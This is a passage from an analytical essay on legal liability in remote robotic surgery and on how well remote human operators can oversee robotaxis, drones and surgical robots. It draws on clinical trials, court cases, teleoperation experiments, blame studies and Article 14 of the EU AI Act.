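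The robot must also be able to stop or limit a malfunction when the signal breaks up. Many systems have a backup connection. If that fails too, the local surgeon can take over at a second console in the operating room, or remove the robot and continue with hand-held instruments. The Japanese guidelines leave the decision to stop to the local team, which follows an emergency manual that both teams have agreed on.

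Surgeons first operated remotely across an ocean in September 2001. Jacques Marescaux and colleagues, working in New York, removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a fibre-optic line. They measured a total delay of 155 milliseconds on a round trip of about 14,000 km, and finished in 54 minutes without complications. A Canadian team then performed 21 operations between two hospitals 400 km apart. According to Mori and colleagues, these projects ended in the mid-2000s because of delays, expensive connections and a halt in the development of suitable robots.

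### The clinical evidence

Wang and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of remote against local robotic surgery, at five Chinese hospitals between December 2023 and June 2024. They assigned 72 patients with a kidney tumour or prostate cancer, but nine withdrew, mostly because they distrusted Chinese-made robots or telesurgery, leaving 32 remote operations and 31 local ones. An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps without obvious injury to a large blood vessel or nearby organ, a change of method, or a postponement caused by a malfunction.

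All 32 remote operations succeeded, and no local surgeon had to take over. The average round-trip network delay ranged from 20.1 milliseconds over 1,000 km to 47.5 milliseconds over 2,800 km. Of the 31 local operations, 30 succeeded. In the other, equipment crushed a cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia, and surgery took place three days later.

The researchers had decided in advance to treat remote surgery as no worse if its success rate was less than ten percentage points lower. Their main analysis, which estimated results for the patients who withdrew, found a success rate two points higher, with a plausible range from three points lower to 15 points higher. That comfortably meets their test, but the test would have allowed almost ten extra failures in every 100 operations, which is a lot. There were no takeovers in 32 operations, but the true takeover rate could still be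 as high as about 9%.

The conditions were also very favourable. Every surgeon had completed more than 500 robotic operations, the hospitals used dedicated lines, and engineers checked the system beforehand. The surgical teams judged their own success, although against fixed criteria and with video to check. One listed affiliation is Edge Medical, which makes the robot. The trial is good evidence that expert teams with excellent connections can match local surgery in these two operations, but no connection failed, so it does not show how well a team copes when one does.

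Other recent reports are encouraging but much weaker evidence, because they have no comparison group and hospitals are more likely to publish their successes. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery From the CRSA 2025 International Consensus Conference* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 500 remote operations on people worldwide. In one older series between Baltimore and Rome, surgeons had to change method twice, once because of a severe heart rhythm disturbance and once because scar tissue made the kidney impossible to isolate. A local team may therefore have to step in even when the network is working.

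Distance is only a rough guide to delay. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes a hysterectomy in Belgium with a delay of 20 milliseconds over about 20 km on a standard connection, the same delay the Chinese trial recorded over 1,000 km. The remote surgeon felt slightly less in control than usual, though a stand-by surgeon in the room helped. The team considered the poor audio a minor issue, but it could matter a great deal during an emergency handover. The London Clinic reported a delay of 48 milliseconds in 2026, when a surgeon in London operated on a prostate cancer patient 2,400 km away in Gibraltar. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* gives an average delay of 164 milliseconds for four operations between Asia and the Middle East, slightly longer than in 2001. The local surgeon did not need to take over in any of them.

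Guidelines differ on whether a delay of 164 milliseconds is acceptable. The Japanese guideline, by Mori and colleagues, allows at most 100 milliseconds of extra delay from the network and signal compression. The international guideline, by Fong and colleagues, allows a total delay of just under 300 milliseconds, and ideally under 200, including the robot's own delay. If a patient were injured during surgery with a 164-millisecond delay, the patient's lawyers would probably cite the Japanese limit and the hospital's lawyers the international one.

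### Taylor: a warning for the hospital

Courts have so far dealt mostly with robots in the same room as the surgeon. The most useful ruling for telesurgery concerns Fred Taylor, who had his prostate removed at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State on 9 September 2008. His surgeon, Scott Bildsten, had performed 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two with the da Vinci robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was his first robotic removal without supervision.

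Intuitive Surgical, the robot's manufacturer, had advised surgeons to start with simple cases. For prostate surgery, it recommended choosing patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery, and tilting them steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had had three lower abdominal operations, and Bildsten did not use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. During the operation, the team found a tear in Taylor's rectum. He later suffered respiratory and kidney failure, became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

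Taylor's side settled with the doctors and the hospital, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. But the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, so the state's supreme court ordered a new trial in 2017.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), the robot's manufacturer relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer can fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The majority held that this does not remove the separate duty to warn the hospital that buys the device. Doctors pass warnings on to patients, but nobody expects them to warn the hospital. The hospital needs the warnings because it decides which surgeons may use the robot. Harrison, the hospital in this case, had required two supervised operations, while two other hospitals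 in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations.

The court also held that strict liability applies to the warnings, so Taylor's widow would not have to prove that Intuitive had been careless. But it allowed Intuitive to argue at the new trial that Bildsten's negligence was a superseding cause, breaking the link between the missing warning and the injury. This argument is strong because Bildsten knew that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate" and operated anyway. The widow would need to persuade a jury that a properly warned hospital would have stopped him.

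Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but thought only the hospital could sue over its absence. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, calls the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. The majority's view seems better suited to telesurgery, because only the hospitals can buy a second network connection, install a back-up console or keep a local surgeon nearby. To prepare, they need the manufacturer to tell them, as well as the surgeon, at what delay the robot freezes.

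The ruling binds only courts in Washington, and it concerned a single hospital that had bought the robot. In telesurgery, one hospital may own the console and another the arms, or a service company may own both. The duty to warn the buyer might then not cover the patient's hospital. The court's reasoning about who needs the warning should still apply to that hospital, but a manufacturer would argue otherwise.

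### Mracek: a robot that failed and a claim that failed

Roland Mracek had prostate surgery at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania on 9 June 2005. During the operation, the da Vinci robot displayed error messages. The team restarted it several times, telephoned technical support and tried moving its arms. A representative of Intuitive, the manufacturer, came to the operating room but could not fix it. The surgeon eventually removed the robot and finished with hand-held instruments, about 45 minutes after giving up on it. A week later Mracek was back in hospital with heavy bleeding. He was left with erectile dysfunction and pain, and sued Intuitive.

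Nobody disputed that the robot had stopped working, but Kelly (2009), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, rejected Mracek's case without a trial, partly because Mracek had no expert report on the robot. Kelly compared two earlier cases. A jury can see for itself that a chicken-cutting machine with an unguarded blade is dangerous, but it needs help to decide whether a truck's bumper has a defective design. Kelly thought a surgical robot was more complex than the bumper.

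Pennsylvania law also lets a claimant infer a defect from a malfunction without identifying the faulty part, if the claimant rules out abnormal use and other reasonable causes. Mracek had not ruled them out. In an operation, those other causes can include the surgeon's many decisions and the other equipment used.

His larger problem was the lack of evidence on causation, which defeated all of his claims. Neither of his doctors had written that the robot's failure caused his condition, and one had described the operation as "very successful". Erectile dysfunction is also a known risk of prostate surgery. The appeal court relied mainly on this lack of evidence. Barry (2010), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, wrote that the claim failed "separate and apart" from the missing expert reports, because nothing in the evidence linked the malfunction to the injuries.

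Even after *Mracek*, a patient does not always need an expert to prove a defect. The same appeal court took a more generous view in August 2025, in a case about a pistol that went off unexpectedly, where Judge Bibas (2025) wrote, "Do not underestimate jurors." Marshall Dennehey's *Third Circuit Court of Appeals holds a product liability plaintiff does not*, a law firm's summary, explains that a claimant needs an expert only when the jury would otherwise have to speculate. Mracek would probably still have lost under that rule, since jurors cannot tell from ordinary experience whether a 45-minute interruption damages nerves.

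A remote operation would make the proof even harder. Leigh Day's *Remote robot assisted surgery raises liability questions* points out that the hardware, the software and the network provider may all have contributed to an injury. Mracek knew which machine had failed, but a telesurgery patient might need separate experts on the robot, the network and the injury.

### What distance adds

No court appears to have published a judgment on an injury during long-distance surgery, which is not surprising given that there have been only a few hundred operations and few serious complications. *The legal and ethical considerations in cross-border telesurgical procedures* mentions legal disputes over errors in remote procedures, and warns that some jurisdictions have no clear rule on whether a surgeon operating from one country can be held accountable in another. The first courts to hear such a case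 will face several questions that did not arise in *Taylor* or *Mracek*.

One question is whether the surgeon was allowed to operate. The American College of Surgeons notes that an American surgeon who operates on patients in several states would need a licence for each. The patient would still have to prove negligence, because operating without a licence does not automatically make a surgeon careless. But the surgeon could face discipline, and their insurance might not cover the claim.

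When surgeon and patient are on opposite sides of a border, it must also be decided which court hears the case and which country's law applies. If the operation had injured the Gibraltar patient, whose surgeon was in England, he could probably have sued in either place, and an English court would normally have applied Gibraltar law, because the injury would have happened there. Those two legal systems are similar. An operation between Shanghai and Kuwait would cause more trouble, because a patient who won in Kuwait might have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*, a 2026 review, warns that malpractice insurance may not match across sites and that no unified international framework exists. A patient who can sue the local hospital avoids most of these difficulties, which gives that hospital a good reason to get a written promise of reimbursement from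 the remote one.

Telesurgery involves two hospitals in credentialing, which means checking a doctor's competence and deciding what they may do. In *Taylor*, Intuitive's lawyer accepted that Harrison could not delegate its duty to assess Bildsten. If other courts agree, a patient's hospital could not rely solely on the remote hospital's assessment of its surgeon. Fong and colleagues recommend that hospitals approve clinicians specifically for remote surgery and that both teams rehearse for bleeding, lost communication and emergency removal of the robot. Even a surgeon experienced in ordinary robotic operations may never have practised handing one over to a stranger.

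Patients must also consent to the arrangement. Fong and colleagues want them to know who is responsible for what, what could go wrong with the network and equipment, how the team would respond, and what the alternatives are. The Japanese guidelines put more emphasis on reassurance, requiring the local surgeon to explain that the team can safely continue if the equipment fails. That would mislead patients if the local surgeon could control bleeding but not finish the operation. The 2026 edition, *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition*, adds model consent documents and contracts.

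A patient who was never told about the network risk might have a claim even if nobody operated carelessly. In most American states, the patient would have to show that the risk caused the injury and that a reasonable person who knew of it would have refused the surgery. A signed consent form protects the hospital against that claim but does not excuse a surgeon who ignores a warning, because the patient agreed to the risk of a lost connection, not to careless surgery.

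### The local surgeon and the division of responsibility

In an emergency, the most important duty is the local surgeon's, who must be able to take over. Fong and colleagues recommend that every remote operation have an approved surgeon at the patient's hospital who can either perform the procedure or control bleeding. This surgeon should be in the room for the critical parts of high-risk operations, but need only be on site and available for others. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* adds that hospitals should decide in advance who may order a takeover and let the bedside team act without waiting for permission.

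Experts disagree about who should answer for the result. The Japanese guidelines distinguish three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who controls the robot | Who is primarily responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Telementoring | The local surgeon, with advice from a distance | Local surgeon |
| Telesurgical support | The local and remote surgeons in turn | Local surgeon |
| Full telesurgery (not permitted in Japan when the guidelines appeared) | The remote surgeon | Remote surgeon |

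For the first two, the hospitals must discuss beforehand whether to divide responsibility and record the result in writing. Holding a local surgeon primarily responsible for a cut that a more senior colleague made from another city is odd, though it makes more sense as a way to keep the local surgeon closely involved. The written agreement can correct an unfair result between the hospitals, but it would not normally prevent a patient from suing the surgeon who made the cut.

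Others hold the remote surgeon primarily responsible. Kusterbeck quotes an ethicist, Angelos, who says the remote surgeon must take full responsibility for the operation and for what happens to the patient. LSU Law Center's *The Telemedicine Physician–Patient Relationship* says remote surgeons can expect to owe the same duties as if they were in the room. It adds that they can also expect to be held liable for equipment problems until such operations become commonplace.

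Fong and colleagues recommend instead that all members of the team share liability, and that the remote surgeon's share may depend on their role in directing the operation, even when somebody else holds the controls. This was supported by 76% of the expert panel, below the conference's 80% threshold, but a jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery then approved it unanimously. The recommendations define the team as the remote surgeon, a local practitioner, nurses and an anaesthetist. This leaves out the manufacturer and the network provider, and several of the paper's co-authors work for companies that make surgical robots or connect them. The recommendation does not bind courts, and it would be unfortunate if they took it as a reason to consider the nurses' liability first.

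### A rising delay and a bleeding vein

Suppose a surgeon in one hospital is using a robot to remove a kidney tumour from a patient in a small hospital 300 km away. Both hospitals are in the same American state, so licensing and jurisdiction cause no difficulty. The delay is normally 45 milliseconds. The robot warns the surgeon if the delay reaches 200 milliseconds and freezes if it reaches 300.

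| Time | Event | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Other traffic fills the line and the delay starts to rise | The network provider's engineers, if they are watching |
| 20 seconds | The delay passes 200 milliseconds and an amber warning appears on the remote console | The remote surgeon, who carries on dissecting |
| 35 seconds | The delay passes 300 milliseconds and the robot freezes with an instrument against the main kidney vein | Both teams |
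| 40 seconds | Blood fills the picture in the operating room | The local team |
| 50 seconds | The remote surgeon asks the local team over the voice line to take over | Both teams |
| 4 minutes | The local surgeon arrives from another floor | |
| 7 minutes | The local surgeon stops the bleeding but has to remove the kidney | |

For 15 seconds, the remote surgeon alone knew of the delay and could have made the patient safer by lifting the instrument away and waiting. If the warning was clear, continuing beside a large vein was probably negligent. Fong and colleagues recommend that surgeons consider the state of the network before any high-risk step. She would have a better defence if the warning was a small number in the corner of the screen, or appeared so often that surgeons had learned to ignore it. Her hospital would be vicariously liable if it employed her. But many American surgeons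 are independent contractors, and the patient would then rely on the surgeon's own insurance.

The local team could not have prevented the tear, because nothing in the operating room showed the delay. Their responsibility began when the robot froze. The nurses could press on the wound and call for help, but only the absent local surgeon could repair the vein. If he had left the building without telling anyone, he would be an obvious defendant.

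If the surgeon was on another floor because the hospital had put him there, the claim is really against the hospital. The hospital might reply that it followed the recommendations. Fong and colleagues class an operation as high-risk when the chance of major bleeding requiring a transfusion exceeds 1.5%, and they cite a large American database in which only 0.3% of robotic kidney removals needed a transfusion. The surgeon would not have had to be in the room if that figure applied. The patient's lawyers would answer that an average is a poor guide to the risk from a tumour next to a major vein, and that the hospital should have assessed this patient. They would have a good chance with a jury, since the recommendations also call for a full risk assessment before each operation.

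The manufacturer chose to show the warning at one end only. Fong and colleagues recommend that the system notify both teams when a network change could affect performance. A warning in the operating room would have helped little if the local team could only watch, because it would have shortened a wait of more than three minutes by at most 15 seconds. But it could have prevented the injury if a nurse had a stop button and permission to use it. The claim against the manufacturer over the missing alert is therefore stronger if the hospitals had given the bedside team that authority.

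The freeze itself is harder to criticise. A robot that kept moving on old commands would be more dangerous, and one that automatically withdrew its instruments might tear whatever they were holding. If the manufacturer had told only the surgeon that the robot freezes at 300 milliseconds, the patient could rely on *Taylor* and argue that a warned hospital would have kept a surgeon in the room. The manufacturer would reply, as Intuitive did, that a surgeon who ignored a clear warning was the superseding cause.

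If the network provider had promised reserved capacity and then let other traffic fill the line, the hospitals could seek to recover some of what they paid the patient, up to any limit in the contract. If the hospitals had bought an ordinary connection to save money, the fault is mostly theirs. Mori and colleagues warn that such connections can perform very differently in the operation than in the test. Even the 99.999% reliability that Fong and colleagues recommend permits about five minutes of failure a year, so the hospitals should have planned for a failure during surgery.

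The patient had a torn vein and later lost a kidney. If an expert testifies that a surgeon in the room could have saved the kidney, the local hospital would be liable for that loss but not for the tear. The remote surgeon could be liable for both, because courts usually hold the person who caused the first injury responsible when careless treatment makes it worse. The jury could then divide liability for the kidney between the surgeon and the hospital.

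All of this depends on proving what happened within a few seconds, and Mracek's claim would have failed at that point. The instrument may have cut the vein on its last delayed stroke, or the patient's breathing may have pushed the vein against it after the freeze. The Japanese guidelines call for a record of which surgeon had control, but that record would not show which of these happened. The patient would also need the video and the delay readings, with synchronized clocks. If the console's clock were 20 seconds ahead of the robot's, nobody could tell whether the fatal stroke came before or after the warning.

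The result changes if the connection fails without warning. Suppose the delay stays at 45 milliseconds until a road crew cuts the cable. The remote surgeon then did nothing wrong, because she did not know of the problem and could not have acted on it. The patient's claim would be against the hospitals, for the missing spare line and the three-minute wait.

### When software performs a step

In the operations described so far, a surgeon guided every cut. According to the American College of Surgeons, a robotic system has also removed a gallbladder autonomously. In the best-known demonstration, at Johns Hopkins University in 2025, the robot operated on pig gallbladders outside the body. There is no comparable evidence for remote surgery on patients, so a court is unlikely to have to decide soon who is liable when a robot operates autonomously. Still, the demonstrated task is specific enough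 to show how responsibility would shift.

Gallbladder removal involves clipping a duct and an artery and cutting between the clips. If software did this while a remote surgeon supervised, she could not be at fault for an unsteady hand. She would still be responsible for choosing a suitable patient, for starting the step only when the anatomy was clear, and for stopping it if she had time. A cut takes perhaps a second, so with a delay of 300 milliseconds and ordinary human reactions, she might see the blades closing on the wrong duct too late to stop them. The main claim would then be against the manufacturer, for software that misidentified the duct, with a possible claim against the hospital for using it.

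If the robot displayed its planned cut and waited for approval, some of that responsibility would move back to the surgeon. If the surgeon had a clear picture and unlimited time, approving an obviously wrong cut would be careless, much like the remote agent's answer about the school bus in Austin. If the picture was ambiguous, the surgeon should be able to refuse and finish the step by hand, or ask the local surgeon to do it.

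Warnings would also matter more. Intuitive could tell surgeons to avoid patients with a high body mass index, and the maker of autonomous software would need to tell both surgeons and hospitals which patients it had tested the software on and how often the software made mistakes. Proof would be harder than in *Mracek*, because software can cut the wrong duct without displaying an error message. A European patient might benefit from the disclosure rules in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, but an American patient would still need an expert.

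If the connection is lost, an autonomous robot could also finish closing a half-placed clip instead of freezing, because software running on the robot beside the patient does not need the network. That might be safer for the patient. But the remote surgeon could neither see nor stop the robot, so the manufacturer would be responsible for how it behaved, and only the local surgeon could intervene.

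## Whether remote operators can oversee, and whom people blame

The remote surgeon in the kidney example had 15 seconds between the delay warning and the robot's freeze, and a jury could well decide that this was long enough to lift an instrument. Many findings of fault depend on the same assumption that the responsible person could have stepped in. Experiments on remote driving and on monitoring several machines show when that is realistic. Other experiments, on whom people blame when a human and a machine both fail, suggest that people may blame even an operator who could hardly have stepped in.

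### Driving with a delay

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, had 25 people drive a simulated car remotely past roadworks, pedestrians and a faulty railway crossing. Each person made five drives with different amounts of added delay and video compression. With 300 milliseconds of added delay rather than 100, they corrected their steering slightly more often, but their average speed did not change reliably. They also crashed 2.29 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true effect could range from about 30% fewer crashes to more than seven times as many.

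The researchers also reported that drivers' heart rates rose, and proposed using heart rate to detect overload before a crash. Their figures don't support this well, because the baseline heart rate is given as 66 beats a minute, but the baseline interval between beats corresponds to 92.

The experiment also could not show how people drive without any delay, because the simulator already took 413 milliseconds to show the effect of turning the wheel before anyone added a delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly six metres in that time. In a 2019 experiment that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe, a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving, but 300 milliseconds clearly did on difficult tasks such as steering between pylons. People steering a mobile robot in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) became significantly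 slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

Real systems already operate near that range. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, 2025) drove a real car over a 5G network and measured an average delay of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen. A signal took only 47 milliseconds to cross the network and return, so most of the delay came from processing and displaying the video. To judge what a remote driver could have done, a court needs the total delay from the event on the road to the car's response, rather than the mostly one-way figures that robotaxi companies gave Senator Markey.

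Remote drivers also make mistakes that have little to do with the network. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers about 14,292 km of remote driving in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers intervened 183 times because of something the remote driver did, about once every 78 km. Interventions were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience.

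*Learning from Disengagements* (2025), which analyzes the same 183 cases, found that 35 of the interventions (about 19%) were for braking too late at a traffic light or sign. Drivers with under 200 km of experience caused 27 of the 35. In 25 of those 27, the driver had seen the light or stop sign and called it out, but did not brake hard enough. A recording of a driver saying "red light" and then driving through it would look very bad in court, but the problem was training and equipment more than carelessness. These drivers had a working brake pedal but had not yet learned to judge braking without feeling the car slow down.

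### Understanding the scene

A remote assistant who joins a car mid-journey has to work out what is happening before giving a useful answer. Most of the available timings come from people inside automated cars. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* cites studies in which drivers took 3 to 20 seconds to respond to a takeover request. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings.

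Remote operators may well need longer than drivers to understand a situation, because a driver who looks up from a phone has been in the car all along and can feel it turn or slow down. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that the accepted account of drivers' awareness does not cover people outside the vehicle. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, a small follow-up by the same team, stopped eight driving videos and asked ten people to describe what was happening and what might happen next. This was a good way to find out what viewers notice, but it did not measure how quickly they understand an emergency.

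Even the in-car figures are enough to assess the Cruise crash. The staff in Arizona had about four seconds in which they might have seen the car dragging the woman. Some drivers can respond that quickly, but it would be unreasonable to expect everyone on duty to do so. This research does not excuse the wrong answer in Austin, because the car was waiting.

### Several machines at once

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide one to four simulated cars through roadworks. The cars' requests all arrived together, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. Participants chose each car's path, while the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

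| Cars needing help | Reported workload, out of 20 | Deviation from the lane centre (one car = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 125 |

Participants also left more requests unresolved as the number of cars rose. Their steering deteriorated less than their ability to reach every car in time. (Another of the paper's measures shows lane deviation quadrupling, but it adds up the deviations of all the cars, so it would rise even if each car drove just as well as before.)

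The design of the controls made almost as much difference as the number of cars. Average workload was 6.1 when participants picked from paths the software suggested and 9.7 when they drew a path with the mouse. With four cars, participants who drew paths missed far more requests. A manufacturer that chooses the wrong interface can therefore overload a worker even when the employer has assigned a modest number of vehicles.

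The experiment had no network delay, and its young volunteers were not professionals, so it cannot establish a safe maximum for a real control room. Some companies propose that one person supervise more than 30 vehicles, according to *What is worse than a back seat driver?*, a critique of replacing safety staff in vehicles with remote ones. That might work if requests arrive one at a time. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and waited for remote staff, causing gridlock, as the robotics professor Missy Cummings recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). If one agent had 43 cars waiting and needed 30 seconds for each, the last car would wait over 20 minutes.

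Watching several machines is easier if it is the only task. In the 2016 study *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one operator watched the cameras of five ground robots patrolling a fence. Operators missed 4% of obstacles, compared with 3% under the original arrangement, and took five seconds rather than four to identify one. But the researchers judged the job too complicated for one person when it also included navigation. The FAA's proposed flight coordinators would mostly be watching, which should make their job easier, although drones move faster than patrol robots.

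### Attention during a long shift

Psychologists have studied monitoring since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tested how well people kept watch for rare signals, as radar operators had to. Later research, summarised in *Underload on the Road*, a 2021 paper on partially automated driving, found that people get worse at detecting rare signals mainly during the first 15 minutes, then level off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during half an hour of a monotonous task.

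Cummings found a similar pattern in driving. She told Physics Today that when her team measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator, it dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were driving the car themselves. The timing agrees with the older research, although lower brain activity does not necessarily mean that a driver will miss a pedestrian.

Limits on working hours therefore solve only part of the problem. The FAA's proposed 14-hour duty day is far too long for continuous monitoring, and even a four-hour shift is long enough for attention to decline. May Mobility's ten-minute break after every 75 minutes is better, although most of the decline would probably come well before the first break. An employer could instead rotate people between monitoring and other work, or send test alerts at irregular intervals.

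This research applies most directly to remote supervisors. An assistant who answers a steady stream of requests has less opportunity to lose attention and is more likely to be rushed or tired.

### What Cummings learned from military drones

Before becoming a professor, Cummings was a US Navy fighter pilot, and as a doctoral student she studied drone operators by sitting beside them in their trailers. In March 2026 she argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that robotaxi companies were repeating the armed forces' early mistakes with drones. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) sets out her five lessons, on delay, the design of controls, workload, training and planning for lost contact.

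Cummings's example of delay is a Waymo car that a remote worker told to turn left. The traffic light was yellow in the worker's video but had already turned red on the street. This is probably the January 2024 incident in which, according to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, a moped rider with a green light fell while apparently reacting to the car. Cummings recommends moving Waymo's assistants closer than the Philippines, but by Waymo's own figures that would save about 100 milliseconds, much less than a person takes to read and answer a question. It would probably help more if the car rechecked the light before acting on the answer, or ignored any answer that arrived too late.

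Cummings reports that confusing controls contributed to many military drone crashes. In one case, the operators shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. Some companies now operate automated shuttle buses with ordinary video game controllers. She says this can lead to mode confusion, in which the operator loses track of what the machine is set to do, and that it was a factor in a recent shuttle crash in Orlando.

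Military crews were overwhelmed when several drones needed attention, and bored when none did, which agrees with the experiments. The armed forces changed their training once they understood which skills the job required. Axios reported that no regulations covered the qualifications of remote robotaxi staff, but Germany had them, and California adopted its new rules the following month. Cummings's last lesson is that a machine needs a safe plan in case it loses its operator. A military drone may fly to a safe area or land by itself, while a robotaxi that stops in the road can block an ambulance.

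These lessons come from accidents and observation rather than controlled trials, and flying a drone at high altitude differs from driving among pedestrians. They are still useful in court, because a company that repeats a well-known mistake will struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

### Whom people blame

In five experiments, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and a second was supposed to correct the first's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale, and in the first three experiments they also rated how much each had caused the death.

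When only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

| Experiment | Participants | Scenario | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one person and five | 3.6 |
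| 4 | 375 | Realistic news story | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic news story | 2.6 |

The last experiment is the best guide to public opinion, and it found a tiny effect. Claims that this research shows people strongly favour machines rely on the earlier, less representative samples.

Another result from the second experiment matters more for remote oversight. Participants gave a machine driving alone 75.6 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian, but only 59.5 when a human was there to correct it and also failed, although the machine had made the same mistake. A company could therefore look less culpable because it had put a person in a position to intervene.

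Later studies do not all agree. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones across situations of varying difficulty. They also blamed drivers more for mistakes in simple situations than in new or complex ones. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, since people can judge machines harshly in general and still blame a machine less when a human is there to share the blame.

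TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a result closer to Elish's moral crumple zone. Participants recognised that automation had made a driver less able to avoid the crash but still blamed the driver most. So telling a jury that people cannot stay alert for hours may not protect an operator.

Koopman imagines that the Cruise car in San Francisco had waited after the first impact, and that a remote operator had told it to pull over and then missed the signs that it was dragging someone. He asks how many people would consider that operator completely blameless. On this evidence, very few would, and some would probably blame Cruise less than they did when the car itself decided to pull over.

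### What this means for juries

Awad and Levine expect jurors to be too lenient with manufacturers when both driver and car make mistakes, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. But the effect on damages could be small. Jurors have to divide 100% of the fault, whereas participants could give both drivers high ratings. If jurors converted the ratings into shares, the human would bear about 56% of the fault in the first experiment and 51% in the national sample. On a $1 million award, that is about $60,000 more than an even split in the first experiment and $10,000 more in the national sample.

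None of these experiments put participants through a trial, where jurors see evidence, hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The Key Largo jury put most of the fault on the driver, which fits the pattern, but his conduct could explain that. The jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, so it was not lenient toward the company.

The humans in the stories were inside the car. People might blame a remote operator less for being poorly paid and watching blurred video, or more for being in no danger. Extra blame matters most when the operator is a contractor or faces criminal charges. Awad and Levine also collected their first two sets of answers in 2017, before the Tempe crash and before most Americans had seen a robotaxi.

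### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and bring it to a safe stop. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

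Article 14 comes close to requiring the four elements of meaningful oversight, but it sets no limit on delay, the number of machines per person, or how long somebody may monitor without a break. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy, so a regulator could use experiments to set these limits. For example, if most people need seven seconds to understand a scene, a stop button that is useful for only four seconds does not make oversight effective. Telling people about automation bias will not keep them alert for a whole shift either.

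Under the act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 applies directly to a surgical robot if AI performs a safety function and the device needs an outside safety assessment. A robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements may contain no AI and so fall outside the article. Cars and drones come under separate vehicle and aviation laws, and Article 14 does not bind their makers directly. The European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way, which would leave none of the three fields directly covered.

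The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to surgical robots.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

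In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies can make matters worse, because officials point to the human overseer to justify using a faulty algorithm, and blame shifts to the overseer when it fails. His examples come from public administration, such as software that advises judges on whether to release a defendant, rather than from vehicles or surgery. But Awad and Levine's experiment found the kind of effect he fears, as blame for the machine fell from 75.6 to 59.5 points even though the machine was no safer.

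Oversight sometimes works very well, which is the best reply to Green. The safety drivers in Las Vegas stepped in 183 times when a remote driver made a mistake, and the operators watching five patrol robots spotted 96% of the obstacles. But each safety driver watched one car from inside it and could brake immediately, and we cannot tell from the records how many mistakes they missed. These results support oversight under similar conditions, but they are weak evidence for putting one distant person in charge of 40 cars.

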